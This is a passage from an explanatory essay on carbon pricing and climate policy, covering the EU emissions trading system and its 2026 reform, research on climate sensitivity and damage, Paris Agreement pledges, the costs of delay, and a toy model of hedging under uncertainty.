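| More than 1,096 million | Governments withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
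| 833 to 1,096 million | Governments withhold everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Governments auction an extra 100 million from the reserve |

The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the latest calculation. The supply of permits up to the end of 2025 came to 20,592,877,431, and companies had used or cancelled 19,569,383,229 of them. That left 1,023,494,202 in circulation, which falls in the second band of the table, so the withdrawal is

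*1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202 permits*

Governments will therefore auction about 16 million fewer permits each month from September 2026 to August 2027. A year earlier there were about 1,148 million permits in circulation, which put the market in the top band, so the withdrawal was 24% of that number, or about 276 million. The two rules give the same withdrawal at 1,096 million permits, because 24% of 1,096 million and 1,096 million minus 833 million are both about 263 million.

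If a withheld permit can be released later, withholding it only delays emissions. The 2018 law therefore required the Commission, from 2023, to cancel permits in the reserve above a certain level, which a 2023 reform fixed at 400 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*, the Commission had cancelled 3.2 billion permits by the end of 2024. That is almost three years of emissions at the 2025 rate, most of which the original caps would have allowed.

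The reserve withdraws permits without a vote by ministers, and in this respect it is closer than any of the carbon taxes to the automatic tightening that the economists' models assumed. But it responds to a surplus of permits, not to news about the climate, so it would withdraw the same number even if scientists found that the climate was twice as sensitive as they had thought.

The surplus also remains. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026) puts it at 1,902 million permits, or 1.7 times the emissions covered in 2025, including permits the EU is holding back.

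### Did the market cut emissions?

Emissions from the covered plants halved between 2005 and 2024, while those from the rest of the economy fell by 17%. Much of the reduction came from power stations, and still does. Their emissions fell by 10.7% in 2024, compared with 0.8% for industry, as reported in Agence Europe's *According to European Commission, emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen* (2025). Subsidies for wind and solar power would have cut some of the power stations' emissions without the market, so the total fall overstates the market's effect.

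Bayer and Aklin estimated what emissions would have been without the trading system. For each country, they used a statistical model to predict emissions in the covered sectors from emissions in the uncovered ones, allowing for economic growth. Before the system began in 2005, the predictions matched actual emissions well. From 2008 to 2016, when permits were mostly cheap, the covered sectors emitted 11.5% less than predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4% to 16.9%. This reduction was about 1.2 billion tons, or 3.8% of all EU emissions in those years. As Bogachev and Venmans note, the method's weakness is that heavy industry can shrink for reasons that hardly affect homes, farms and cars.

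Comparing similar companies avoids most of that problem. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, by Colmer, Martin and colleagues, found that regulated manufacturers in France cut their CO2 emissions by 14 to 16% relative to similar unregulated ones. It found no detectable loss of economic activity and no sign that firms had shifted their emissions to unregulated companies. The data end in 2012, so they don't cover the effects of an €80 carbon price on factories.

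Bogachev and Venmans bring the comparison up to 2023. The system covers only plants above a certain size, such as combustion plants of more than 20 megawatts, so some plants just below the threshold emit similar amounts without needing permits. They matched 1,101 covered plants in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway with 1,806 uncovered plants in the same country. Because of the system, the covered plants' emissions were about 12% lower in 2008–2012, 18% lower in 2013–2020 and 41% lower in 2021–2023.

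The last figure is the least certain. Its standard error allows anything from about 21% to 57%, and the gas crisis of those years may have affected the two groups differently. The sample also has a disproportionate number of small plants, and it shows no clear effect in Norway. Bogachev and Venmans consider their estimates a lower bound, partly because governments were by then also regulating plants outside the trading system, and partly because the largest plants in the sample cut the most. Carbon Cap Management, an investment firm that trades in carbon markets, helped to fund the work.

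Other studies they review disagree about the early years. One found no reduction in Lithuania up to 2010, another found a 20% reduction in Germany between 2007 and 2010, and a third found no effect on British emissions up to 2012. Most estimates for 2008 to 2012 are reductions of near 10%, which is surprising because many economists thought the price was too low to matter.

Bayer and Aklin argue that firms were responding to the price they expected. A new boiler lasts for decades, and the system was part of European law, so permits that were cheap in 2013 might not be cheap in 2030. The British study gives this some support, since regulated firms spent 20 to 30% more on research and filed 100 to 150 more low-carbon patents, even though their emissions had not yet fallen. Grubb had argued in the 1990s that firms develop clean technology for markets they can already see. In this case, a weak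 market with a credible future seems to have been enough for them to start developing it.

| Years | Yearly fall in the cap | Permit price | Estimated effect on emissions (Bogachev and Venmans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | None | Zero by the end | Small; used as the baseline |
| 2008–2012 | None | Below €10 by 2012 | −12% |
| 2013–2020 | 1.7% | About €5 for most of the period, about €20 in late 2018 | −18% |
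| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | Above €80 in 2021, briefly €100 in 2023 | −41% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | €63 in April 2025, about €75 in July 2026 | No estimate |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | | |
| 2031–2035, proposed | 3.7% | | |
| 2036–2040, proposed | 1.7% | | |

### Why the rules became stricter

It is impossible to separate the causes by looking at one market, but this one differs in several ways from the carbon taxes that governments froze or repealed.

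The most important feature is probably that the cap falls every year without a vote. British Columbia's tax stopped rising once its schedule ran out, but the EU's cap keeps falling even if legislators deadlock. Opponents have to assemble a majority to stop it, and until 2026 they were mostly fighting over how much faster it should fall.

The EU also has a permanent body, the Commission, whose job includes proposing changes. The law requires it to review the market regularly, so the market's faults come back onto the agenda even when no one is campaigning about them. A revision then needs the approval of the Parliament and a large majority of member states, but no single government can veto it.

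Money also helped the system survive. Auctions brought in about €43 billion in 2025 and have raised more than €270 billion since 2013, about three quarters of which went to national governments under a formula that favours poorer countries. A government that wanted to abolish the market would have to replace that income, just as Sweden would have to replace the revenue from its carbon tax. Industry received free permits worth about €255 billion over the same period. Companies holding spare permits lose money when the price falls, which gives some of them a reason to defend the system.

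Voters hardly noticed the system, which charges power stations and factories. Canada likewise kept its carbon price on large emitters when it scrapped the one on consumer fuel. The long period of low prices may also have helped, since it gave industry little reason to fight the system while the registries and auctions became established and companies got used to complying.

It took thirteen years after the market opened for permits to reliably cost more than €10. The EU knew about the surplus soon after the financial crisis, but did not agree on the reserve until 2015 or start it until 2019. Free permits were meant as temporary protection but still make up more than two fifths of the total.

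### The softening of 2026

Part of European industry and several governments turned against the system because of high energy prices. In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, wrote to the Commission that the system was an "existential risk" for key industries. Italy had earlier called for its suspension. Spain, the Netherlands and five others asked the Commission not to weaken it severely.

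The Commission made some concessions. In April it proposed to stop cancelling the permits in the reserve, so that they would be available if the market ran short. In July it proposed lowering the cap more slowly after 2030. It also wants to cut the reserve's top rate of withdrawal from 24% to 12%, starting in 2028. Industries such as steel and cement would keep some free permits until 2038, instead of losing them all by 2034 as a charge on imports replaced them. In return, companies would have to invest in cleaner production. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) reports that the EU could also buy up to 260 million tons of foreign credits between 2036 and 2040. In 2021 the EU had barred companies from using such credits, after the credits had helped to create the surplus.

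Environmental groups and the Commission both have a point. WWF estimates that the proposals would allow an extra 2 billion tons of emissions, almost two years' worth at the current rate. The Commission replies that the current path would bring the cap to zero around 2040, sooner than the law requires, and that the proposed path still fits the EU's target of cutting emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040. A fall of 3.7% a year would also be steeper than any before 2024, but from 2036 the cap would fall only as fast as it did in 2013.

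The slower cap would not start until 2031, but it could affect emissions sooner. If firms cut emissions while permits were cheap because they expected prices to rise, they may also cut less now if they expect the rules to loosen. Bruegel's *The EU emissions trading system works* (2026) cites survey evidence that manufacturers respond to the carbon price but want reassurance about the direction of policy.

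The outcome of the reform is still open. A leaked compromise in November offered industry further concessions on free permits and foreign credits (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). In early December the reform survived an important vote despite resistance from the centre-right (Euronews, *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion*, 2026). European leaders want a final deal by the end of March 2027.

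### Heating and road fuel

In 2023 the EU also agreed on a second market, for the fuels used in cars, homes and smaller industries. Fuel suppliers will have to buy all of their permits at auction. The market was due to open in 2027, but the EU has postponed it until 2028.

In June 2026, before it opened, governments and the Parliament agreed to soften it. If the price goes above €45, the EU will release 40 million extra permits, twice as many as under the earlier plan. Unlike the safety valve in the American proposals, this does not cap the price, because the number of extra permits is limited.

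In July ten countries, including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission to reconsider the second market as part of its review, but the Commission declined. In November eight others warned that more delay would prolong Europe's dependence on imported fossil fuels, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). Part of the revenue will go into a fund for vulnerable households. Bogachev and Venmans think a political backlash like Australia's is the greatest threat to European carbon trading, and that support for poorer households will be essential to prevent one. However, Canada ended its fuel charge despite paying rebates to households.

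## What was known by 2020 and how governments responded

Europe's carbon market became stricter without any decisive news about the climate. The seven modelling teams had expected such news at a decision date just after 2020, which has now passed.

### What researchers learned

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. More than thirty years of research left that range almost unchanged. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence about clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021, which allowed it to narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

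The teams' date was therefore almost exactly right for climate sensitivity, but governments still couldn't tell from the research which of the two modelled worlds they lived in. With the usual best guess of 2.5°C as the starting point, the bad case was a sensitivity of 4.8°C, which the teams had given a 5% chance. The IPCC's wider "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C leaves a chance of up to about 5% that sensitivity is above 5°C. Twenty-five years of research had barely changed the odds of the bad case, but it had largely ruled out a very mild one. This matters for the hedge because, by interpolation from the results of Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, a moderate start is cheaper at a sensitivity of 3°C only if the warming ceiling is above about 2.3°C. Governments have since chosen lower ceilings.

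Climate sensitivity also mattered less than the other unknown, the damage from climate change. Manne's summary in the proceedings edited by Nakićenović and colleagues shows that, on average across the seven models, emissions would keep rising for about 50 years even if governments knew from the start that sensitivity was high. Only high damage made it worthwhile to stabilise or reduce emissions within a few decades.

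Estimates of damage have risen, and economists disagree about them more than before. In *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming*, Nordhaus (2017) reviewed 25 years of revisions to his own DICE model. The environmental parts had changed little, while the estimates of world output, damage and the social cost of carbon had changed a lot. After adjusting for inflation, the social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $5 per ton of CO2 in the 1992 version to $31 in the latest version he reviewed. At the higher figure, Nordhaus's example household would pay $248 a year instead of $40.

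Not all of this sixfold increase reflects worse news about the climate. Damage in DICE is a share of output, so a richer future world loses more from the same warming. Nordhaus had also halved the rate at which he discounted the welfare of later generations, from 3% a year to 1.5%, a choice he and Cline had argued about on ethical grounds. Still, the increase is close to the 7.8-fold rise in damage that the teams had treated as a one-in-twenty risk. A government that took its carbon price from Nordhaus's model would have received news nearly as bad as the teams had in mind, but in small revisions over 25 years.

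Other estimates are much higher. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon at about $190 per ton. *The 10th anniversary of the Paris agreement on climate*, a 2025 article, cites damage estimates of 10 to 20% of world output by 2050 and a social cost of carbon above $1,000. The highest figures need some caution. Researchers in Potsdam published a much-quoted estimate in 2024 that put the loss by mid-century at 19%, but they retracted it in December 2025 because of errors in the data.

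Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Economists used to add up the expected harm to farming, coasts and other sectors, while many newer studies extrapolate from how national economies responded to past temperature changes. Sanderson and O'Neill (2020) point out in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* that estimates of the damage from a given amount of warming can differ tenfold depending on the assumptions.

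The most encouraging development was the fall in clean energy costs. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar farms cost about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4 cents in 2024. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage to $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Manne and Richels had expected carbon-free energy to still cost $54 per ton of CO2 more than fossil fuels in 2030. New wind and solar plants now often produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil plants, even without a carbon price. However, they don't supply power on a still night, and there are no comparably cheap low-carbon alternatives yet for steel, cement and aviation.

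The fall in costs partly supports both sides of the dispute over timing. Later emissions cuts did become cheaper, as the advocates of a gentle start had predicted. But much of the fall came after Germany, and then China and others, paid for large numbers of solar panels while they were still expensive, which better supports Grubb's side. If every government had waited for cheap solar power, it would probably have arrived later.

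| | Earlier figure | Around 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, likely range | 1.5–4.5°C (1979) | 2.5–4°C (2021) | Unchanged |
| Social cost of one ton of CO2 | $5 (Nordhaus's 1992 model) | $31 (Nordhaus's 2017 version) | $190 (US government, 2023); some estimates above $1,000 |
| New solar power, per kilowatt-hour | About 40 cents (2010) | 6 cents | 4 cents (2024) |
| New onshore wind power, per kilowatt-hour | 11 cents (2010) | 4 cents | 3 cents (2024) |
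| Battery packs, per kilowatt-hour of storage | Above $1,000 (2010) | About $140 | $108 (2025) |

How much damage climate change will do is still uncertain, so a government that waited for certainty before revising its policy would still be waiting.

### Carbon prices and emissions

In Yohe's model, the hedge required a tax of about $14 per ton of carbon in 2020. That is $3.70 per ton of CO2, or roughly $9 in today's money.

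According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), there are now 87 carbon taxes and permit markets. They cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 per ton, double the 2016 average. In 2010, only 7% of CO2 emissions carried a price, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. Much of the growth in coverage came from China, which opened a national permit market for its power stations in 2021.

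The $21 average is more than twice the hedged tax, but it leaves out emissions that carry no price. The average across all emissions is

*0.29 × $21 + 0.71 × $0 = about $6 per ton*

This is about two thirds of what Yohe's hedge called for in 2020. An uneven price also cuts emissions less than a uniform one with the same average. On Nordhaus's 1992 cost curve, firms' emissions cuts grow with roughly the square root of the price. A $21 price on 29% of emissions would therefore cut total emissions by a little over half as much as a $6 price on all of them, assuming that priced and unpriced emissions are equally easy to cut.

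Governments also give many permits away. In 2025 they collected $107 billion from carbon prices, less than $2 for each ton the world emitted. More than 85% of this came from Europe and Central Asia, where the average price is $68 a ton, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Revenue from carbon taxes, as opposed to permit markets, fell 20% that year, largely because Canada ended its fuel charge.

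The world has therefore ended up with roughly the low starting carbon price that economists recommended for 2000, but about two decades late and only in some places. By then, the recommended price had risen. Nordhaus's 1992 model implied a price of $5 for 2015, or about $7 in today's money, which is close to the current world average. His 2017 version gave $31, or about $47 in today's money.

World CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 22.7 billion tons in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2020, even though the pandemic cut them by roughly 5% that year. They reached 38.4 billion tons in 2025, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a slight fall to 38.2 billion in 2026, partly because the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies. But emissions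 from deforestation and peat fires are rising, so total CO2 emissions will probably grow from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tons.

Rising emissions don't by themselves show that governments ignored the economists. None of the seven models' recommended policies stabilised world emissions before 2020. On the later path that Wigley, Richels and Edmonds drew to 550 parts per million, emissions rise to about 11 billion tons of carbon in the 2030s, then begin a long, steep decline. Measured the same way, fossil emissions in 2025 were 10.5 billion tons, or 11.7 billion with deforestation. The world has therefore come close to that peak, or passed it, about a decade early.

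Some signs suggest that the decline is getting closer. Total CO2 emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. China, which emits about a third of the world's fossil CO2, will probably emit 0.9% less this year than last. But total greenhouse gas emissions have still grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to the latest UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary, which the climate blog Desdemona Despair reproduces in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tons, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

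The more serious departure from the advice was that most governments did not adopt policies that would make a later change of course easier. Nordhaus (2018), who did not favor drastic cuts, wrote in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* that countries had adopted only minimal climate policies and that the latest data showed no major improvement in emissions. He thought they were unlikely to meet the 2°C target even if they soon introduced ambitious policies, and he found that the carbon price needed to meet their targets had risen as they delayed. In the version of DICE he was using, even the path that best balanced costs and benefits, which let warming pass 3°C by 2100, required stronger policies than governments had adopted.

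### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the closest governments have come to the step-by-step policy in the models. Governments agreed that each country would write its own pledge and replace it every five years with a stronger one, whereas at Kyoto they had negotiated national ceilings. They also review their collective progress every five years. The agreement sets a series of decision dates, but a country that misses its pledge or writes a weak one faces no penalty.

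Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade had assumed that the world would find out in 2020 or 2035 whether CO2 had to stay below 450, 550 or 650 parts per million. In Paris in 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, which implies a ceiling of roughly 450 parts per million or less. This was a choice about how much risk to accept, as Azar had said it would have to be, not a scientific discovery. For anyone planning around that ceiling, the limit was the strictest of the three, and it came five years before the earlier of the two dates. CO2 will average 427.7 parts per million this year and, at its recent growth of about 2.5 a year, will reach 450 in about nine years.

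The first round of stronger pledges was due in 2020, but many countries waited until 2021 because of the pandemic. The European Union raised its 2030 target from 40% below 1990 emissions to 55% below. The United States promised to halve its emissions from 2005 levels by 2030, and China said its emissions would peak before 2030 and reach net zero before 2060. UNEP calculated in 2021 that the new pledges would lower the emissions expected in 2030 by 7.5%. Limiting warming to 2°C required a 30% reduction, and limiting it to 1.5°C required 55%.

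In the second round of pledges, which set targets for 2035, fewer than a third of countries had submitted one by the end of September 2025, according to NewClimate's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak, and it has tended to set modest targets and then beat them. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries kept their promises, about 0.3°C less than a year earlier. Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that drop to a change of method and another 0.1°C to American commitments from the Biden years, which leaves about 0.1°C for everything else.

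| UNEP report | New pledges counted | What the pledges would achieve | What the limits required | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2020–21 round | 7.5% off expected 2030 emissions | 30% for 2°C, 55% for 1.5°C | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 2025 round, under a third of countries | Little further change | | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2025 round, about two thirds of countries | 2035 emissions 11–15% below 2025 | 24% for below 2°C, 45% for the lowest remaining overshoot of 1.5°C | 2.6°C |

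The latest of these reports, which UNEP published in October 2026, projects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their pledges in full and 2.8°C on current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP also concluded that it is now too late to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. In Yohe's model, world emissions fell by a third over ten years after the bad news arrived. The pledges for 2035 would cut emissions by less than half as much.

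UNEP puts the gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5°C path at 16 billion tons of emissions in 2035. With the benchmark it used a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion tons. Rogelj (2026), who co-wrote UNEP's report, warns that the smaller gap isn't progress. UNEP had to replace the old benchmark because past delays had put it out of reach, and the new one lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C instead of about 1.6°C. According to Rogelj, even the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their long-term net-zero targets, now leads to 2.1°C of warming. That is worse than a year earlier, mainly because the United States has reversed its climate policies.

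Projected warming under current policies has still fallen by about 1°C since the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Some of that drop comes from better projection methods, and it is hard to say how much of the rest the agreement caused, because cheap solar power would have lowered emissions under almost any treaty.

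### The American withdrawals

Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

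Domestic policy changed just as sharply. In 2022 Congress passed a large set of clean energy subsidies, and in 2025 a new Republican majority ended many of them. Like Bush's voluntary registry, the subsidies left no general carbon price for a later government to raise. They also cost the Treasury money, which made repeal tempting.

The United States made these changes when it changed presidents, not in response to discoveries about the climate. UNEP estimated that the second US exit from Paris would directly add about 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century. The exit may also have effects that are harder to measure, such as making other governments hesitate over cuts that the second largest emitter has refused to make.

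### What the delay cost

Sanderson and O'Neill tried to estimate the cost of starting late. They took the 2013 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, began every run in 1970, and allowed no emissions cuts until a chosen year, after which the model followed the cheapest path. They used start dates for the cuts from 1980 onwards and varied the climate sensitivity, the price of clean technology and the discount rate. In one set of runs, warming had to stay below 2°C or 1.5°C, and they counted only the cost of cutting emissions.

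| | 2°C, starting in 1980 | 2°C, starting in 2020 | 1.5°C, starting in 1980 | 1.5°C, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions per decade after the start | +6% | −30% | −5% | −70% |
| Highest yearly cost, share of world output | 13% | 16% | 18% | 25% |
| Total discounted cost, compared with a 1980 start | | About 20% more | | About twice as much |

If climate policy had started in 1980, the world could have met the 2°C limit while its emissions still grew slightly until 2020, and the yearly cost would have taken 50 years to reach 3% of output. If it starts in 2020, the cost reaches 3% within five years. Waiting another five years raises the necessary cut in emissions from 30% to 45% per decade.

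The cost of delay depends heavily on the target. Each year of delay around 2020 added roughly half a trillion dollars to the total cost of the 2°C limit, a little over half a percent of one year's world output, and about $5 trillion to that of the 1.5°C limit. Forty years of delay raised the discounted cost of the 2°C limit by only a fifth, as advocates of a gentle start would have expected. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade had found the same pattern in 1997 for ceilings of 550 and 450 parts per million.

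The absolute costs in this study are probably much too high. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that staying below 2°C would lower world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7%, far less than the 16% in DICE (Sanderson and O'Neill's summary also gives a higher peak of 18%). In the model, technology gets cheaper by 2.5% a year whatever governments do, so an early start doesn't make solar panels cheaper sooner. The model can also cut emissions abruptly at no extra cost, although power stations and cities change slowly. Both simplifications make delay look less costly than it is, so the comparison between start dates, though more useful than the dollar figures, probably understates the difference.

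In a second set of runs, Sanderson and O'Neill removed the temperature limits and let the model balance the cost of cuts against climate damage, using a wide range of damage estimates. In the middle of the range, the best level of cuts and its cost hardly depended on when the world started. But delay removed many of the better outcomes. The best policy kept warming below 2°C in 18% of the runs when cuts began in 1980, but in only 5% when they began in 2020. The share that stayed below 1.5°C fell from 5% to zero. Delay was like going without insurance, in that the loss showed up more in the bad cases than in the middle one. Each further year of delay was also adding about $0.6 trillion in discounted climate damage.

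*The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability*, a 2021 paper, goes further, concluding that an early start is better "in all cases". It considers effects that DICE leaves out, such as damage that slows economic growth and investment that locks countries into polluting equipment. Those effects could well be large. But "all cases" is too strong, because the answer also depends on the target and the discount rate. A government that discounts the future heavily and accepts 3°C of warming would lose much less by waiting.

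UNEP measures the effect of delay in degrees of warming rather than in money. Five more years of emissions at the current level add around 200 billion tons of CO2 to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. To meet UNEP's old benchmark, countries would have had to cut emissions by 5.0% a year from 2019. They now need to cut 5.7% a year until 2035, and even that would lead to more warming than the old path allowed. For comparison, the 2020 lockdowns cut fossil emissions by about 5%, and emissions rebounded the next year.

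Even on UNEP's new path, the world would have to remove about 320 billion tons of CO2 from the air to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. At $100 a ton, well below today's cost of capturing CO2 from the air with machines, that would cost $32 trillion. The newer removal methods, which don't include planting trees, take out less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

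## Whether advice to hedge encourages endless postponement

Governments started late, and the economists who told them a small start would be enough may deserve some of the blame. Their advice may have persuaded governments to do less than they otherwise would have, or given cover to politicians who meant to wait anyway. Or governments may have ignored it. A separate question is whether a government could follow the advice faithfully and still take only small steps forever.

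### Cause, cover or neglect

If the advice caused the delay, there should be signs that governments acted on it. Aldy and Stavins looked for Nordhaus's influence on policy and found only one case where his research had directly shaped it. In 2008 a federal court faulted the Department of Transportation for not assigning a dollar value to the CO2 emissions that a fuel economy rule would prevent. The Obama administration then set up a working group, which used Nordhaus's DICE model and two others to estimate the social cost of carbon. In 2010 the group estimated the cost of a ton emitted in 2015 at $28, and in 2013 it raised that estimate to $45.

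Federal agencies used the social cost of carbon in their cost-benefit analyses. A review of more than 50 regulations from 2008 to 2013, which Aldy and Stavins cite, found little evidence that the figure changed whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs, and it affected the choice between versions of a rule in only a few cases. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that set the figure, and agencies then used $1 to $3 a ton, counting only damage inside the United States and discounting future damage at up to 7% a year. The one number that went straight from Nordhaus's model into government was therefore, if anything, a reason to cut emissions.

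Aldy and Stavins think the rest of his influence was indirect and hard to trace, and they ask fellow economists to be more modest about their effect on policy. But they studied only one economist, and advice can affect policy without leaving evidence that it did. They mention the view of Charles Schultze, who advised President Carter, that economists sometimes do most by stopping bad ideas. The moderate hedge was partly advice against strict early targets. When a policy is never adopted, there is little evidence of who stopped it, so a lack of traceable influence is a weaker sign that the advice had no effect than it would be for advice to do something.

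Still, a government persuaded by the seven modelling teams would have adopted a small carbon tax. The United States, where most of these economists worked, never adopted one. The senators who voted 95 to 0 before Kyoto objected mainly to the exemption of developing countries and to the cost. China's emissions grew faster than any other country's, and there is no reason to think its government was following DICE.

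Yohe, one of the seven modellers, concluded in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (2007) that governments had ignored the call to treat climate change as a risk to manage, which had "fallen on remarkably deaf ears". He complained that many in American policy circles gave uncertainty as their main reason not to act, although uncertainty is the reason to hedge. His examples included Philip Cooney, a White House official without scientific training who, according to the *New York Times*, had repeatedly added references to uncertainty to official documents on climate science.

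Yohe tried to persuade policymakers with an example they already accepted. In 2003 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had explained that the bank sometimes preferred a policy that was slightly worse if its forecast was right but much less harmful if the forecast was wrong. It had guarded against falling prices even though most standard models did not predict them. The example illustrates the logic of insurance well, but the Federal Reserve can start gently and correct itself because it meets every few weeks and can change interest rates without asking Congress. A government that needs a new law for each correction cannot rely on being able to do the same.

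The claim that advice to hedge gave cover for delay has the best support, at least for the United States. Parson and Karwat concluded that the debate over step-by-step decisions had been less useful for near-term policy than it might have been, partly because the analysis had been drawn into the wider political quarrel over early action, "with resultant loss of precision". Bush's adviser Hubbard, for example, repeated the economists' reasons for a slow start but left out their carbon price. In 2008 Mort Webster, a climate policy modeller at MIT, wrote that the studies had "appeared to lend support for delayed mitigation".

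Politicians could neglect the advice and still use it as cover for delay, by ignoring the half that cost money and quoting the half that did not. Aldy and Stavins borrow a colleague's comparison of economic analysis to a light bulb or a rock, since policymakers can use it to see better or throw it at their opponents. In Franta's history, people used the oil industry's cost estimates in the second way. It is harder to say how much the cover mattered. Opponents of climate policy had many other arguments, including doubts about the science that the economists never shared, and would probably have managed without this one.

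### Why waiting looks safe

An excuse for waiting works only if the public finds it reasonable. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, whose experiments Jones and Seville had used against Bush's plan, tested why people might accept one. Their openDemocracy article, *Why 'wait-and-see' won't do*, summarises the results. They gave graduate students plain descriptions of past emissions, CO2 levels and temperatures from the IPCC's 2001 report and asked how the climate would respond if emissions changed, a task that needed no mathematics.

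Two thirds of the students thought that temperature responds immediately to a change in emissions, and even more thought that holding emissions near their current rate would stabilise the climate. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare the atmosphere to a bathtub in which the water keeps rising until somebody closes the tap about halfway. Waiting to see whether there is a problem works only if each step is quick, from noticing harm to passing a law to lowering the temperature.

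They suggest that low public support for climate policy may owe more to this mistake than to uncertainty or to people caring little about the future. That goes beyond the experiment, which measured understanding, not support, and tested students, who aren't typical voters. Someone who understands how greenhouse gases build up may still prefer to wait. But the mistake does change how people hear the advice to hedge moderately, because the economists' models included the delays and a listener may leave them out.

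### A toy example of the hedge

Suppose governments had listened carefully and done what the economists said. A toy example, with invented numbers, shows when that would have been enough.

A government may have to cut emissions by *R* units in total. It cuts *x* units now, at a cost of *x²*, so that deep cuts cost disproportionately more than shallow ones. With probability *p* the news turns out to be bad, the whole of *R* proves necessary, and a later government makes the remaining cut at a cost of *(R − x)²*. If the news is good, nobody has to do any more. The expected cost is

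*x² + p × (R − x)²*

and it is lowest when

*x = p × R / (1 + p)*

With *R* at 10 and a one-in-four chance of bad news, the best first cut is 2.5 / 1.25 = 2. That cut costs 4 now and another 64 later if the news is bad, for an average total of 20. Doing nothing now costs 25 on average. Doing nothing is never the best choice under this reasoning as long as there is any chance of bad news.

So far the example assumes, as the economists' models did, that the later government always follows through. Suppose instead that it does so only half the time, and that leaving the need unmet costs four times as much as meeting it. After bad news the remainder then costs, on average, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 times as much as before. In the formula, *p* becomes 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, and the best first cut nearly doubles:

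*x = 0.625 × 10 / 1.625 = about 3.8*

| First cut | Expected cost if later governments always follow through | Expected cost if they follow through half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| 3.8 | 24.1 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from starting. When follow-through is unreliable, going from 0 to 2 saves 18.5, and going from 2 to 3.8 saves another 5.5. Doubts about later governments therefore justify a larger hedge, but not making the whole cut at once, which is the most expensive choice in both columns.

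The example is less reassuring if the news never comes. The first cut of 2 leaves a task of 8. If the task then grows by 25% before the next decision, because emissions elsewhere have risen and people have built more coal power stations, the second government again faces a task of 10, works out the best hedge, and cuts 2. So does the third. After five rounds, each government has followed the advice exactly and the world has paid 4 in each round, but the task is still 10. Without growth, the same rule would shrink the task by a fifth each round, leaving 3.3 after five.

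The rule leaves *R / (1 + p)* after each round, so the task stands still when its growth rate equals *p*. A government that thinks bad news unlikely makes small cuts, so its task is more likely to stop shrinking. With *p* at 5%, a task that grows by more than 5% a round gets bigger even if everybody hedges faithfully. The larger hedge for unreliable governments does better, and would reduce a task growing by 25% a round to about 2.7 after five rounds.

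Each government in this example expects the news before its next decision. A government that suspected the news might never come would cut emissions more. Cheaper technology also shrinks the task. But the climate record is much like the version in which the task grows, since world emissions kept rising and countries came to need steeper yearly cuts.

### The news that was always about to come

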